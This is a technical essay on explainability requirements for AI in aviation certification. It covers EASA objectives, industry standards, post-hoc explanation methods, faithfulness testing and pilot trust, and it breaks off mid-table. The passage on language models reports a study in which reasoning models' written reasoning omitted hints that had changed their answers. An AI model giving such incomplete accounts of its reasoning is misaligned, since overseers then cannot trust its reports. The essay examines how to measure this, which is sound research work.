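The human-factors block covers operational explainability (objectives EXP-10 onwards), interface design, the handling of errors and failures, and how the person and the system share tasks. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Designers fix such divisions in advance at level 2A, but at level 2B the pilot and the system can redistribute tasks during the flight. The pilot therefore has to know what the system currently controls as well as why it acts.

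EASA includes the fourth block, safety risk mitigation, because it accepts that applicants may not always be able to explain how a model produces its outputs. An applicant might document the images used to train a runway detector, measure its errors and study its layers, and still be unable to say why it responds to a certain pattern of light. The applicant then has to contain the remaining risk by other means, such as a runtime monitor with a conventional landing aid as a backup.

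Without this block, EASA would have to reject most neural networks or falsely claim that somebody understands them. But it also lets applicants avoid explanation work that is possible but expensive. An authority should therefore ask for a list of unmet objectives, with the reason for each and the measure that covers the resulting risk.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed rules, it argues that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. If "understand" means following the model's own reasoning, this rules out every deep network, including a runway detector whose output is checked by an independent system. If tracking the inputs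 and outputs is enough, good recording would meet the requirement, and EASA already asks for recording. The association's wording allows both readings, but only the first requires interpretability.

### EXP-01 to EXP-07

Seven objectives set out most of what EASA wants for development and post-operational explainability.

| Objective | What the applicant does | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
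| EXP-01 | Lists everyone except end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise | A list of recipients |
| EXP-02 | Describes what each of them needs | A list of needs |
| EXP-03 | Chooses and documents methods that meet those needs | Explanations of the model, its outputs or both |
| EXP-04 | Designs the system to indicate its confidence in the learned component's output | A confidence level |
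| EXP-05 | Designs it to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | A warning |
| EXP-06 | Designs it to monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | A warning |
| EXP-07 | Designs it to monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | A warning |

For a runway detector, the list under EXP-01 might include the engineer who maintains the training images, the certification specialist and the accident investigator. Under EXP-02, the explanations should at least help these people connect inputs with outputs, detect bias that remains in the model, and establish that it has no unintended behaviours. Explanations alone cannot achieve the last goal, because finding one unintended behaviour does not rule out others.

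Of the seven objectives, only EXP-03 produces an explanation. For image networks, EASA suggests several methods taken from Cima and colleagues' project. Engineers can examine the whole model by displaying its filters, or by finding or generating the images that activate part of it most strongly. To explain one output, they can fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around that input, or draw a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that appear to have mattered most. EASA calls these methods illustrative and expects better ones to emerge. None of the seven objectives requires the applicant to show that the chosen method accurately reflects what the model did, or to use a model that people can read.

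### Confidence and monitoring

The other four objectives concern reliability. An output such as "Runway, 96 per cent" gives a pilot the detector's confidence level but does not show how it found the runway. EASA defines explainability as information on *how* an application produces its results, so a confidence level is not an explanation under that definition. Both the confidence level and the test for it belong with trustworthiness.

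Engineers run that test by counting the detector's correct answers. Suppose the detector reports about 96 per cent confidence on each of 2,000 independent test images. If that figure is accurate, the detector should be right on about 1,920 of them. If it is right on only 1,700, its success rate at that confidence level is 85 per cent, and a pilot who believes the display will rely on it too much. Engineers call a model *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its success rate. They can check this without knowing how the model works.

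Calibration holds only for conditions like those of the test, so EXP-05 is also necessary. A network may report 99 per cent confidence on a picture unlike anything in its training data. EASA wants the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. If 5 per cent of the training images show rain, a rainy approach is within range, but if 40 per cent of the approaches at a new airport take place in rain, the distribution has changed even though every picture passes the range check. An aircraft can check the range immediately, but detecting a change in distribution requires records from many flights.

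EXP-06 is harder still, because a system in flight usually has no correct answer to compare its output with. It can reject an impossible output, such as a runway that moves 200 metres between two frames, but it needs a cross-check with another source to detect a runway position that is plausible but wrong.

There is an argument for EASA's decision to treat monitoring and confidence indications as part of explainability. The agency says that monitoring may contribute to operational explanations and that these should include the confidence indication where necessary. EASA considers information relevant if it helps the user judge an output, and a pilot who reads "light conditions outside approved range" has a good reason to ignore the detector. NIST also includes recognising the limits of a system's domain under explainability, as its fourth principle.

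The grouping can still mislead people who write requirements. An applicant could meet EXP-04 to EXP-07 and report that four explainability objectives are satisfied, even if the system has never given a reason for any of its outputs. It is safer to write the confidence and monitoring requirements separately from the explainability requirements, with error rates as their pass criteria.

### Why learning assurance comes first

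EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in a system's performance, and says that explainability is impractical without that confidence. This reasoning makes most sense for a bad model, such as a runway detector that often marks taxiways as runways because a fifth of its training images were mislabelled. An accurate saliency map would show which pixels led the detector to mark a particular taxiway, but this would help the crew very little, because they had no grounds for relying on the output.

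The claim is too strong if taken literally. Engineers can draw the map without any learning assurance, and it may help them find the wrong labels. EASA relies on this when it asks for explanations that detect remaining bias, and it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance. Explanation and learning assurance therefore depend on each other during development, and engineers will alternate between them.

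The claim is more convincing for end users. If half of an assistant's suggestions were wrong, a crew that carefully read the reasons for each might catch most of the errors, but would do better to switch the assistant off. Explanations help a person find the occasional bad output from a system that is usually right.

Learning assurance does not depend on giving end users explanations, and it does not guarantee that anyone can understand the model. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner workings of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough. It also warns that current technology may not meet some of EASA's objectives.

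### How the duties vary

Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. EASA adjusts the depth of the other three blocks to the system's AI level and criticality. The AI level mostly determines what the end user needs to know. EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at all AI levels, so the demands for it vary mainly with criticality.

A hypothetical network that cleans up radar data for an existing display is at AI level 1A, but has assurance level C if its failure could have major effects. Its maker must give the authority thorough development evidence but does not have to give the crew new explanations. A hypothetical system that prepares the cabin for landing under the crew's direction is at AI level 2A, but might need only assurance level D. Its maker has to prove less about the model, but must give the crew feedback on what the system has done.

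Criticality also decides whether EASA will consider a system at all. For now, Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* limits supervised learning to level C or less critical levels. For air traffic systems, the same limit excludes software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2, or levels 1 to 3 on the AL scale. Applicants also may not reduce the assurance level of parts inside the learned component. Two networks inside one AI component therefore cannot each be given a lower level because they back each other up, although conventional design sometimes allows this for two independent parts.

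This limit probably improves safety more in the short term than any of the explainability objectives, because it keeps models that nobody fully understands out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. An applicant cannot avoid the limit by providing a better display.

The duties also apply again when a developer changes an approved model. EASA distinguishes four kinds of change. EXP-04 to EXP-07 apply again in all four, the choice of explanation methods under EXP-03 in three, and the analysis of recipients and their needs in only one. That seems right, since retraining can easily worsen a model's calibration but does not change what an accident investigator wants to know.

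A tool that an organisation uses on the ground may not need all of this work. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An AI tool that drafts inspection plans might therefore need no qualification while an engineer rechecks every line, because the plan's safety then depends on the engineer. If the engineer starts skipping lines, the tool should be qualified.

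### What is proposed and what is binding

No aviation-wide EU rule yet requires applicants to meet the EXP objectives. EASA is preparing one in stages, partly because of the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules on AI safety components take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

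EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divides the work into four parts. The first two are a general framework for AI trustworthiness and guidance on how to comply with it. The third adapts the rules for the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, and the fourth adapts them for other domains, such as aerodromes. The task could eventually amend 14 existing regulations, on subjects from pilot licensing to drones, along with several other sets of rules.

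EASA published its first draft under this task, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the title given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the specifications as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover systems that assist people or work with them (AI levels 1 and 2). EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and does not permit them to keep learning in service.

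Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses and that a second NPA would apply the general framework to individual domains. EASA told Halldale that the second NPA will also connect the framework to existing aviation regulations. Until it does, the first draft gives manufacturers a good forecast of what EASA will want, but they cannot comply with it as law.

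However, an individual manufacturer may already face binding requirements. In its second AI roadmap, from 2023, EASA said it was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements it writes for one project when the existing rules do not cover a new feature. An objective such as EXP-04 could therefore be binding on one manufacturer while the rest of the industry treats it as advice.

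The move from ethics to law has also shifted some topics between blocks. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation about the consultation, matches EASA's ethics objectives with articles of the AI Act. In his notes, over-reliance moves from the ethics assessment to human factors, and interaction with AI moves to explainability. Over-reliance fits better under human factors because specialists in that field can measure it in a simulator.

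### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is still a draft and, like its predecessor, is guidance. According to EASA, it extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent.

The central text on explainability seems to have changed little. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the paper's opening chapters, describes the same division between operational and development explainability, and the content of an explanation still depends on its audience. The changes around that text matter more. The details here come from the blogger's summary, so the paper's own wording should settle any doubt.

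One change is that Issue 03 treats the operational domain and the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can trace an output of conventional software to a certain rule, but for a learned model would instead say that the output arose inside the declared limits. That statement may support reliance just as well, but it is a claim about trustworthiness and does not explain how the model produced the output.

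The risk-mitigation block has also changed emphasis. In Issue 02, EASA justified it by the difficulty of opening the black box, but according to mefby, it now covers advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. For such systems, EASA distinguishes remote oversight, where a person steps in after an alert, from delegated oversight, where a separate system monitors in place of a person. A remote supervisor needs an explanation quickly, while delegated oversight requires measurable limits like those in EXP-05 to EXP-07 instead of an explanation.

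The most contentious addition may be a credit for *net safety benefit*. A developer who can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall could apply for an assurance level one step lower. The credit would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a fixed floor, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea is sensible, since certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do and ignored the accidents it might prevent. But if the development objectives continue to scale with criticality, a good safety record could also reduce the applicant's explanation work. The credit would then favour performance over understanding, at least for systems with enough service experience to prove the benefit.

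The draft could also allow off-the-shelf large language models, under strict criticality limits and with careful evaluation of their performance. Nobody can tell from its weights how such a model works, so regulators would have to base approval almost entirely on evidence of its behaviour.

### The FAA, the industry standard and a space framework

The FAA published Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024 and does not seem to have replaced it. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, traces it to a 2022 advisory committee recommendation that the FAA start working on AI assurance. The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" that sets out how the FAA plans to develop its methods. The roadmap's seven principles support introducing AI in small steps within the existing aviation system, with an emphasis on treating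 AI as a tool, not a human.

The roadmap is a plan for the agency, so it gives applicants no test to pass under any of the three terms. Its emphasis on tools suggests a difference from EASA. A pilot needs to know what a tool does, when it works and when it has failed. EASA's idea of collaboration at level 2B also includes shared goals and explanations that allow negotiation. An American applicant might therefore have less reason to build an assistant that can negotiate with the pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates methods for verifying such systems, based on work that ended in September 2024.

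Engineers are likely to find more detail in an industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, whose documents authorities often accept as a way to show compliance. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish in June 2026. The standard covers supervised learning in models that stay fixed in service, for both aircraft and air traffic systems.

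The committee holds that people cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model or trace its details to the functions it serves. It therefore has developers define the learned component and its data processing as a single unit, then control how they specify, train and verify it, rather than try to restore that understanding. The committee describes this approach as performance-based, and even calls safety in machine learning synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. The 737 MAX is a reason for caution about that claim, because software can meet every threshold in a bad specification and still be unsafe. The committee addresses this by taking the specification from the ordinary safety assessment of the whole system, which the standard leaves in place.

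The first issue excludes human factors, so it does not cover what the crew should see. A separate group within the committee is working on guidance for end users' needs.

In Slingerland and Perry's space-sector framework for The Aerospace Corporation, users set the objectives and judge the features behind an output, which gives them a larger role than in any of the aviation documents. This suits a satellite operator that owns the mission and bears most of the loss if it fails. It would suit an airliner less well, because passengers do not set the objectives and an authority has to judge the system for them.

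| Framework | Explainability | Interpretability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Separate objectives for end users and for engineers, authorities and investigators | No objective requires a readable model | The overall aim, which all four blocks support |
| FAA roadmap | No test for applicants | No test for applicants | Safety assurance, by methods still to come |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, draft standard | Nothing on end users' needs in the first issue | Treated as unavailable for complex models | Controlled development and performance at agreed thresholds |
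| Slingerland and Perry | No separate attribute | Users understand and agree with the features behind an output | Users' confidence that the system meets their objectives throughout its life |

In Europe, the draft standard and Issue 02 both stop at assurance level C for aircraft, but for air traffic systems the draft standard extends to SWAL 2 and AL 3, which Issue 02 excludes. A controller's tool at SWAL 2 could therefore comply fully with the standard and still be ineligible under EASA's guidance.

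The gap on human factors could cause more trouble, because a manufacturer may discover it late. A runway detector that shows the crew only a symbol could meet the entire draft standard. If EASA then required the project to meet the operational objectives, the manufacturer would have to add explanations to a finished design, and might find that the model can't provide any that a pilot could use.

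## Whether computed explanations describe what the model did

A manufacturer in that position would probably turn to post-hoc methods, which compute an explanation from an existing model. These methods don't require redesigning the model, and some don't need access to its internal workings. But because a separate program produces the explanation, it can be clear and well timed and still be wrong about the model. An applicant therefore has to test the explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what determined the output.

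EASA calls any explanation of a single output "post hoc", which would include the path an engineer traces through a readable decision tree. The model followed that path to reach its output, so there isn't the same doubt about whether the explanation describes what the model did.

### What each method claims

The simplest way to make a saliency map is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Cima and colleagues do this with a network that detects aircraft. They slide a rectangle of the image's average colour across a picture of a helicopter and brighten each pixel in the map according to how far the probability of "helicopter" falls when the rectangle covers it. In the three pictures they print, that probability is 1.00, 0.91 and 0.99, so hiding part of the scene made little difference. Engineers need to see these probabilities as well as the map, because maps usually show relative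 importance and the brightest patch may mark a region that barely affected the result.

Covering one region at a time also misses cues that can substitute for each other. Suppose a runway detector can recognise a runway from either the threshold stripes or the edge lines. Its confidence stays at 0.97 when the rectangle covers only the stripes or only the lines, so the map is dark in both places. Covering both lowers its confidence to 0.10.

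A second kind of saliency map uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all 786,432 values for a 512 × 512 colour image, whereas sliding a 32-pixel square across the image in steps of 16 pixels would take 961 runs. However, the gradient describes only tiny changes, and a detector that is already almost certain may hardly respond to a tiny change in any pixel, including those it depends on.

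The gradient method has many variants. *Guided backpropagation* keeps only positive values on the way back through the network, to make the map look better by concentrating on what supports the prediction. *Grad-CAM* produces a coarser map from the network's later layers. All these saliency maps show which parts of an image the network was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. If a map highlights the near end of a runway, the network might be responding to the painted numbers, the tyre marks or the change from grass to asphalt.

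Local approximation replaces the model with a simpler one that holds only near a particular input. Cima and colleagues give the general form as a search for the simple model g that minimises

> E(g) = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates it, π gives more weight to inputs near the one in question, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It generates inputs around the original one, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with a limited number of terms to the results. For images, it divides the picture into patches of connected pixels and greys out different combinations of them. The weight on each patch then serves as the explanation.

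The result of a local approximation depends on the range of inputs it is fitted to. Suppose a diversion assistant's score for an airport stays the same until the crosswind exceeds 25 knots and then falls steeply, and today's crosswind is 20 knots. An approximation fitted between 17 and 23 knots shows that crosswind has no effect, while one fitted between 5 and 35 knots shows a strong effect. Both describe the model correctly over their own range, but a pilot who is told only that crosswind has no effect would not know that the score would drop sharply if the wind rose by eight knots.

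A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "Toulouse would rank first if the crosswind at Bordeaux were above 27 knots". Software finds it by searching for the smallest such change. This is the easiest post-hoc claim to check, because an engineer can enter 28 knots and see whether the ranking changes. It also answers the contrastive question that Bernard and colleagues found people tend to ask. But the same ranking may have dozens of counterfactuals, including changes in fuel or runway length, and the software has to choose which to display. With images, the smallest change is often a set of faint, scattered pixel changes that no camera would produce, so developers have to restrict the search to changes with a physical meaning.

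Example-based methods present other cases for comparison. Some select *prototypes*, typical cases that the model handles well, and *criticisms*, cases that fit it badly. Others retrieve the training images most similar to the current one. These comparisons provide information about the network only if the software measures similarity using the network's internal values. Two approach images can have nearly identical pixels and still produce very different values in the layer that decides the output.

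Images generated to activate part of a network can mislead too. Cima and colleagues started from random noise and maximised the class "background" in a fixed box, but the image still contained a small object resembling a helicopter because other boxes had affected the search. They warn that published examples of such images are usually the easiest to interpret.

### A Shapley value worked out

Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the software adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes with each, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

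A hypothetical diversion assistant scores Bordeaux from 0 to 1 based on the fuel that would remain on arrival and the weather there. The score is 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with fuel alone, 0.30 with weather alone, and 0.90 with both.

| Order of adding the inputs | Contribution of fuel | Contribution of weather |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, then weather | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Weather, then fuel | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
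| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages sum to 0.70, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.90. Fuel alone adds 0.30 and weather alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them. This split is a convention based on Shapley's idea of fairness, and nothing in the model corresponds to it.

The calculation also depends on what "neither input" means. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes a reference value, called the *baseline*. Suppose the figures above used average fuel and weather from past diversions. A pilot who asks why Bordeaux ranks above Toulouse needs Toulouse's fuel and weather as the baseline instead. The score with that baseline might be 0.60. Changing only the fuel to Bordeaux's value might raise it to 0.65, and changing only the weather might raise it to 0.85. With both of Bordeaux's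 values, it is 0.90 as before. Fuel now adds 0.05 and weather adds 0.25, whichever is changed first.

Shapley values for the same score from the same model rank fuel above weather when the baseline is the average diversion, but weather above fuel when the baseline is Toulouse. Both calculations are correct. If a requirement calls for Shapley values without specifying the baseline, the applicant can choose which factor ranks higher.

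Inputs that vary together cause a further problem. Suppose a model uses headwind but not fuel burn, and the two always rise and fall together in the data. Some explanation software fills in a missing input by estimating it from the inputs that are present. If the headwind raises the output by 0.30, knowing either quantity is then enough to produce the whole rise, so the software attributes 0.15 to each, even though the model never used fuel burn. Other software substitutes values without regard to the correlation. It correctly attributes nothing to fuel burn, but it has to run the model on impossible flights, such as one with a strong headwind and very low fuel burn.

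Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so for most models the software samples some of them or uses shortcuts, and the values it displays are estimates.

Contributions that add up are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the total can be correct even when every amount is assigned to the wrong input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that Cima and colleagues describe, also conserves a total as it passes "relevance" back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer.

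### Testing an explanation against the model

Early tests checked whether an explanation changes when the model does. Adebayo and colleagues ran such tests on saliency maps in 2018, and Cima and colleagues summarise the results. One test compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one. An untrained network cannot recognise anything, so if the two maps look alike, the method has not captured anything the network learned. Another test used a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that reflects how a network connects images with labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

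The gradient method and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but guided backpropagation failed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that some widely used methods depended on neither the training data nor the network's parameters. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

That comparison is important for runways, which consist largely of sharp edges. A method that only traced edges would outline the runway clearly in almost every approach picture. Pilots and engineers would find the map just as convincing if the detector had actually learned to recognise the parked aircraft beside the runway. An applicant can repeat the randomisation test on its own detector with little effort, and has little excuse for skipping it. But a pass shows only that the map responds to the weights, and such a map can still highlight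 the wrong region.

Engineers test this more directly by deleting inputs. They grey out the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, run the detector again, and compare the drop in confidence with the drop from greying out the same number of pixels at random. If greying out the top-ranked tenth of an image lowers the detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.35, and greying out a random tenth lowers it only to 0.91, the ranking has identified pixels that the detector's output depends on.

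Part of that drop may occur because a runway image with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can fill the hole with plausible grass or asphalt instead, but then the result depends on how well they fill it. Retraining the network on images with holes would remove this problem, but the test would then be on a different network from the one that will fly. The safest course is to repeat the test with several kinds of filling and see whether the method still beats random deletion.

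Planting a known cause in the training data provides a right answer to compare with the explanation, which neither test does. For a runway detector, engineers could add a small grey square to one corner of every training image that contains a runway. After training, they would test the detector on new runway images with and without the square. If detection falls from 98 per cent with the square to 12 per cent without it, the network relies on the square, and a faithful map should highlight it. The engineers can then count how often each explanation method highlights the square.

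Cima and colleagues describe a small experiment in which the developers of LIME trained a classifier to tell dogs from wolves. The classifier used the snow in the background, and when it misclassified a husky as a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow. This shows that a post-hoc method can reveal a false cue. It is weaker evidence of how often the method would miss one, since snow is easy to highlight because it fills a definite part of the picture.

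The planted causes should therefore include some that have no specific location in the image. In a story that circulates among machine-learning engineers, a tank detector had learned to recognise the time of day the photographs were taken. Time of day affects the brightness and colour of the whole picture, but a saliency map would still highlight some part of it, perhaps the tank. An applicant who tested a method only with grey squares could give it a perfect score and then use it on a detector that fails in evening light.

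Comparing several methods is the weakest test, because they can share an error. Cima and colleagues report that an older technique, DeconvNet, is nearly equivalent to the gradient method, so agreement between those two provides little more evidence than running one of them twice. Disagreement is more informative, but it does not always mean a method is wrong. LIME and a counterfactual may identify different factors because they are designed to answer different questions.

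All of these tests give an average over many cases. If the maps show the planted cause in 95 per cent of images, a pilot looking at one map still cannot tell whether it is among the 5 per cent that miss it. Applicants should report results separately for difficult conditions, as they would for the detector's errors, because a method that works in clear daylight may fail in rain.

### Language models that state their reasons

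Many current large language models write out a line of reasoning before they answer, so an assistant built on one could explain a diversion in fluent sentences without a separate explanation program. The reasoning is itself an output of the network, and nothing in the way these models work guarantees that it mentions everything that determined the answer. Like a post-hoc explanation, it may omit something that mattered, even though it is written before the answer.

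Researchers measure how often a model's written reasoning omits a cause of its answer by adding a known cause to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Omissions were more common on the harder of the two question sets.

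Those models date from early 2025 and developers have replaced them several times since, so the percentages should not be used in a safety assessment of a current assistant. The questions were also academic rather than operational, but the method still applies. An applicant could add "the captain usually prefers Toulouse" to the assistant's input, collect the cases in which this changes the recommendation, and count how many of the stated reasons mention the captain's preference. If the stated reasons mention it in all of 299 such cases, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that the omission rate for that kind of influence is below 1 per cent. Other influences, such as the order in which the airports are listed, would need their own tests.

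When a task is hard, a model's written reasoning arguably deserves more credit as an account of how it reached its answer. A model may be able to choose between two answers without writing anything down, but it may be unable to complete a long fuel calculation without writing out the intermediate figures and using them in later steps. Engineers can test whether the model is using what it wrote by changing a figure halfway through the text, letting the model continue, and checking whether the final fuel figure changes accordingly.

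The same check helps with claims of traceable reasoning in cockpit assistants. Many airline crews structure their decisions with FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. An AI assistant that follows FOR-DEC could list the weather and fuel under "facts", Bordeaux and Toulouse under "options", and the crosswinds under "risks and benefits", then continue to a recommendation. Its reasoning would be traceable in the sense that the crew could follow every step in an order they know from training, and an investigator could retrieve the steps afterwards.

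How well the list reflects the real cause depends on how the assistant produces it, and two different methods could produce identical text. If a conventional program fills in each stage and passes only that content to the next, the list records what the program did. If a language model writes the whole list at once, it may have selected Bordeaux before it wrote the first fact, and it may have included the other entries because a FOR-DEC analysis normally contains them.

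To tell them apart, engineers could choose cases in which the assistant recommends Bordeaux and presents the crosswind at Toulouse as the deciding factor, while the other factors favour Toulouse. If another factor also favoured Bordeaux, the recommendation could rightly stay the same without the crosswind. The engineers would then change the entry under "risks and benefits" from 34 knots to 10 and rerun the assistant from that point. If it still recommends Bordeaux in most cases and gives a new reason, the crosswind probably did not decide the matter. Until an applicant has results of this kind, a display in FOR-DEC order is evidence only that the explanation suits its user, not that it is faithful.

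### What EXP-17 leaves open

EASA's requirement on this subject is a single sentence, objective EXP-17 in Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper*. For each output relevant to the user's task, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA sets out anticipated means of compliance for EXP-11 to EXP-16, some of them a page long, but none for EXP-17.

The wording of EXP-17 can also be read in more than one way. Suppose a display states "Bordeaux before Toulouse: crosswind 12 against 34 knots". On a loose reading, this explanation is valid if the crosswind figures are correct. On a stricter reading, it is valid only if those crosswinds made the model put Bordeaux first. A maker who adopted the loose reading could satisfy EXP-17 with a display that gave correct weather data but was always wrong about the model. EXP-17 would then require nothing beyond the ordinary checks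 of the display.

Neither EASA's later notice presenting Proposed Issue 03 nor its summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions a validity test for explanations. The looser wording in its 2026 account concerns how much to explain and does not address accuracy. The detailed drafts may contain a test, and applicants should check them, but it would be unwise to plan a programme on that assumption. Language models are a further gap because EASA classes them as hybrid AI, which Issue 02 does not yet cover.

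An applicant could fill the gap with a requirement such as this one for the diversion assistant:

> Whenever the display names a deciding factor between two airports, that factor shall account for more of the difference in their scores than any other. The applicant shall verify this on 2,995 representative rankings by giving the second airport the first airport's value for one factor at a time and rerunning the model. In every case, substituting the value of the named factor shall close the gap between the scores by more than substituting the value of any other factor.

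The Toulouse figures from the Shapley example illustrate the test. Toulouse scores 0.60 and Bordeaux 0.90, a gap of 0.30. Bordeaux's weather would raise Toulouse's score to 0.85 and reduce the gap to 0.05, while Bordeaux's fuel would raise it only to 0.65 and leave a gap of 0.25. The display should therefore name the weather. If its software had used the average diversion as the baseline, the display would have named fuel and failed the test.

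With no failures in 2,995 rankings, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that the display names the wrong factor less than once in 1,000 times. However, changing one factor at a time misses factors that back each other up, like the stripes and edge lines on the runway. It can also create impossible flights when factors vary together. The applicant should change such factors as a group, and the display should name the group. A computer can run the test overnight without pilots, so it costs far less than a simulator trial.

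The assistant could run the check in flight. A model with eight factors needs eight extra runs, which would take a fraction of a second for a model of modest size. If the named factor fails the check, the display can leave out the reason and show only the ranking and the data, since a missing reason is easier for a crew to deal with than a false one.

Accident investigators may want to repeat the test for a single flight. Under EXP-09, EASA expects applicants to record enough data to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the end user. This data is enough to repeat the test only if investigators can also run the same version of the model. The applicant should therefore keep every version used in service, and record the exact explanation the crew saw.

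### Faults that imperfect explanations can find

During development, even an imperfect explanation can suggest a useful test. For example, Cima and colleagues' aircraft detector misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training data included pictures of the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part with a cone's triangular outline. This resemblance may have caused the error. Engineers can test that by putting cones of other shapes in front of the camera, or by training a second network without the R66 pictures and seeing whether the error disappears.

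They propose that engineers assume the model uses its data in a way that does not match operating conditions until they have enough evidence to reject that assumption. This is useful because it stops engineers from treating a sensible-looking map as proof that the model is sound. They also worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports an existing belief. For example, an engineer who examines 20 maps but remembers only the 15 that highlight the runway has learned little about whether the model is sound. They warn that people who apply these methods blindly may become more confident than they should be.

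Good data checks would arguably have found many of these faults without any explanation. Cima and colleagues accept this for the tank detector. They require pictures with and without tanks to be spread evenly over the hours of operation, and the training set in the story would not have met that requirement. But nobody is likely to have listed "resembles the rotor mast of an R66" among the conditions to check. An explanation method can still point to that cue because it starts from the trained network.

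Engineers can also use explanations that are much less faithful than those a flight crew needs. Suppose that maps of a detector's mistakes suggest 40 possible false cues, and follow-up tests confirm 10 of them. The engineers have wasted some effort on the other 30, but they can now correct 10 faults before the system enters service. If the same method explained outputs to a crew and was right equally often, three out of every four explanations would be false, and a crew on approach would have neither the time nor the tools to find out which. EASA allows applicants to reuse their development methods for operational explanations, but they should reuse only methods that have passed a validity test on the outputs the crew will see.

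## Whether explanations help pilots and controllers decide

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without improving its users' decisions. Researchers can only test whether decisions improve by having people use the system. Most researchers who have done this in aviation measured how much pilots or controllers liked the explanation, or how often they agreed with the advice. People who accept everything a system proposes would score highly on both measures.

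### Trust that matches what the system can do

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but other factors matter too. For example, a controller who is too busy to work without a tool may use it despite distrusting it. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches the system's capability.

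Trust also needs *resolution*, which is how closely it follows changes in the system's capability. Suppose a diversion assistant is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent of the time near thunderstorms. A pilot who gives it the same moderate trust in both conditions trusts it too little in clear weather and too much near thunderstorms. An explanation could help by showing that today's ranking of diversion airports depends on an old storm report.

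Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: what a system has done, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Explanations mostly cover how it works. The Aegis operators who compared the system's outputs with their own decisions learned from what it had done. A trial therefore has to show that explanations add something to what operators learn from experience with the system.

EASA lists several influences on trust, including explanations and whether the result matches what the user expected. Agreement with expectations is a poor guide to whether a result deserves trust, because an assistant is most useful when it is right and the user is wrong. Approval ratings have a similar flaw, since an explanation that rightly lowered trust by revealing a malfunction would count as a failure.

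EASA has separately surveyed aviation professionals on how far they would accept AI in their work. The answers can help an airline predict where staff may resist AI and decide what to cover in training. They are not evidence that any system is trustworthy, because professionals' opinions of a runway detector, for example, can differ from how reliably it detects runways.

### One hundred advisories

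Suppose a system gives its users 100 advisories, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
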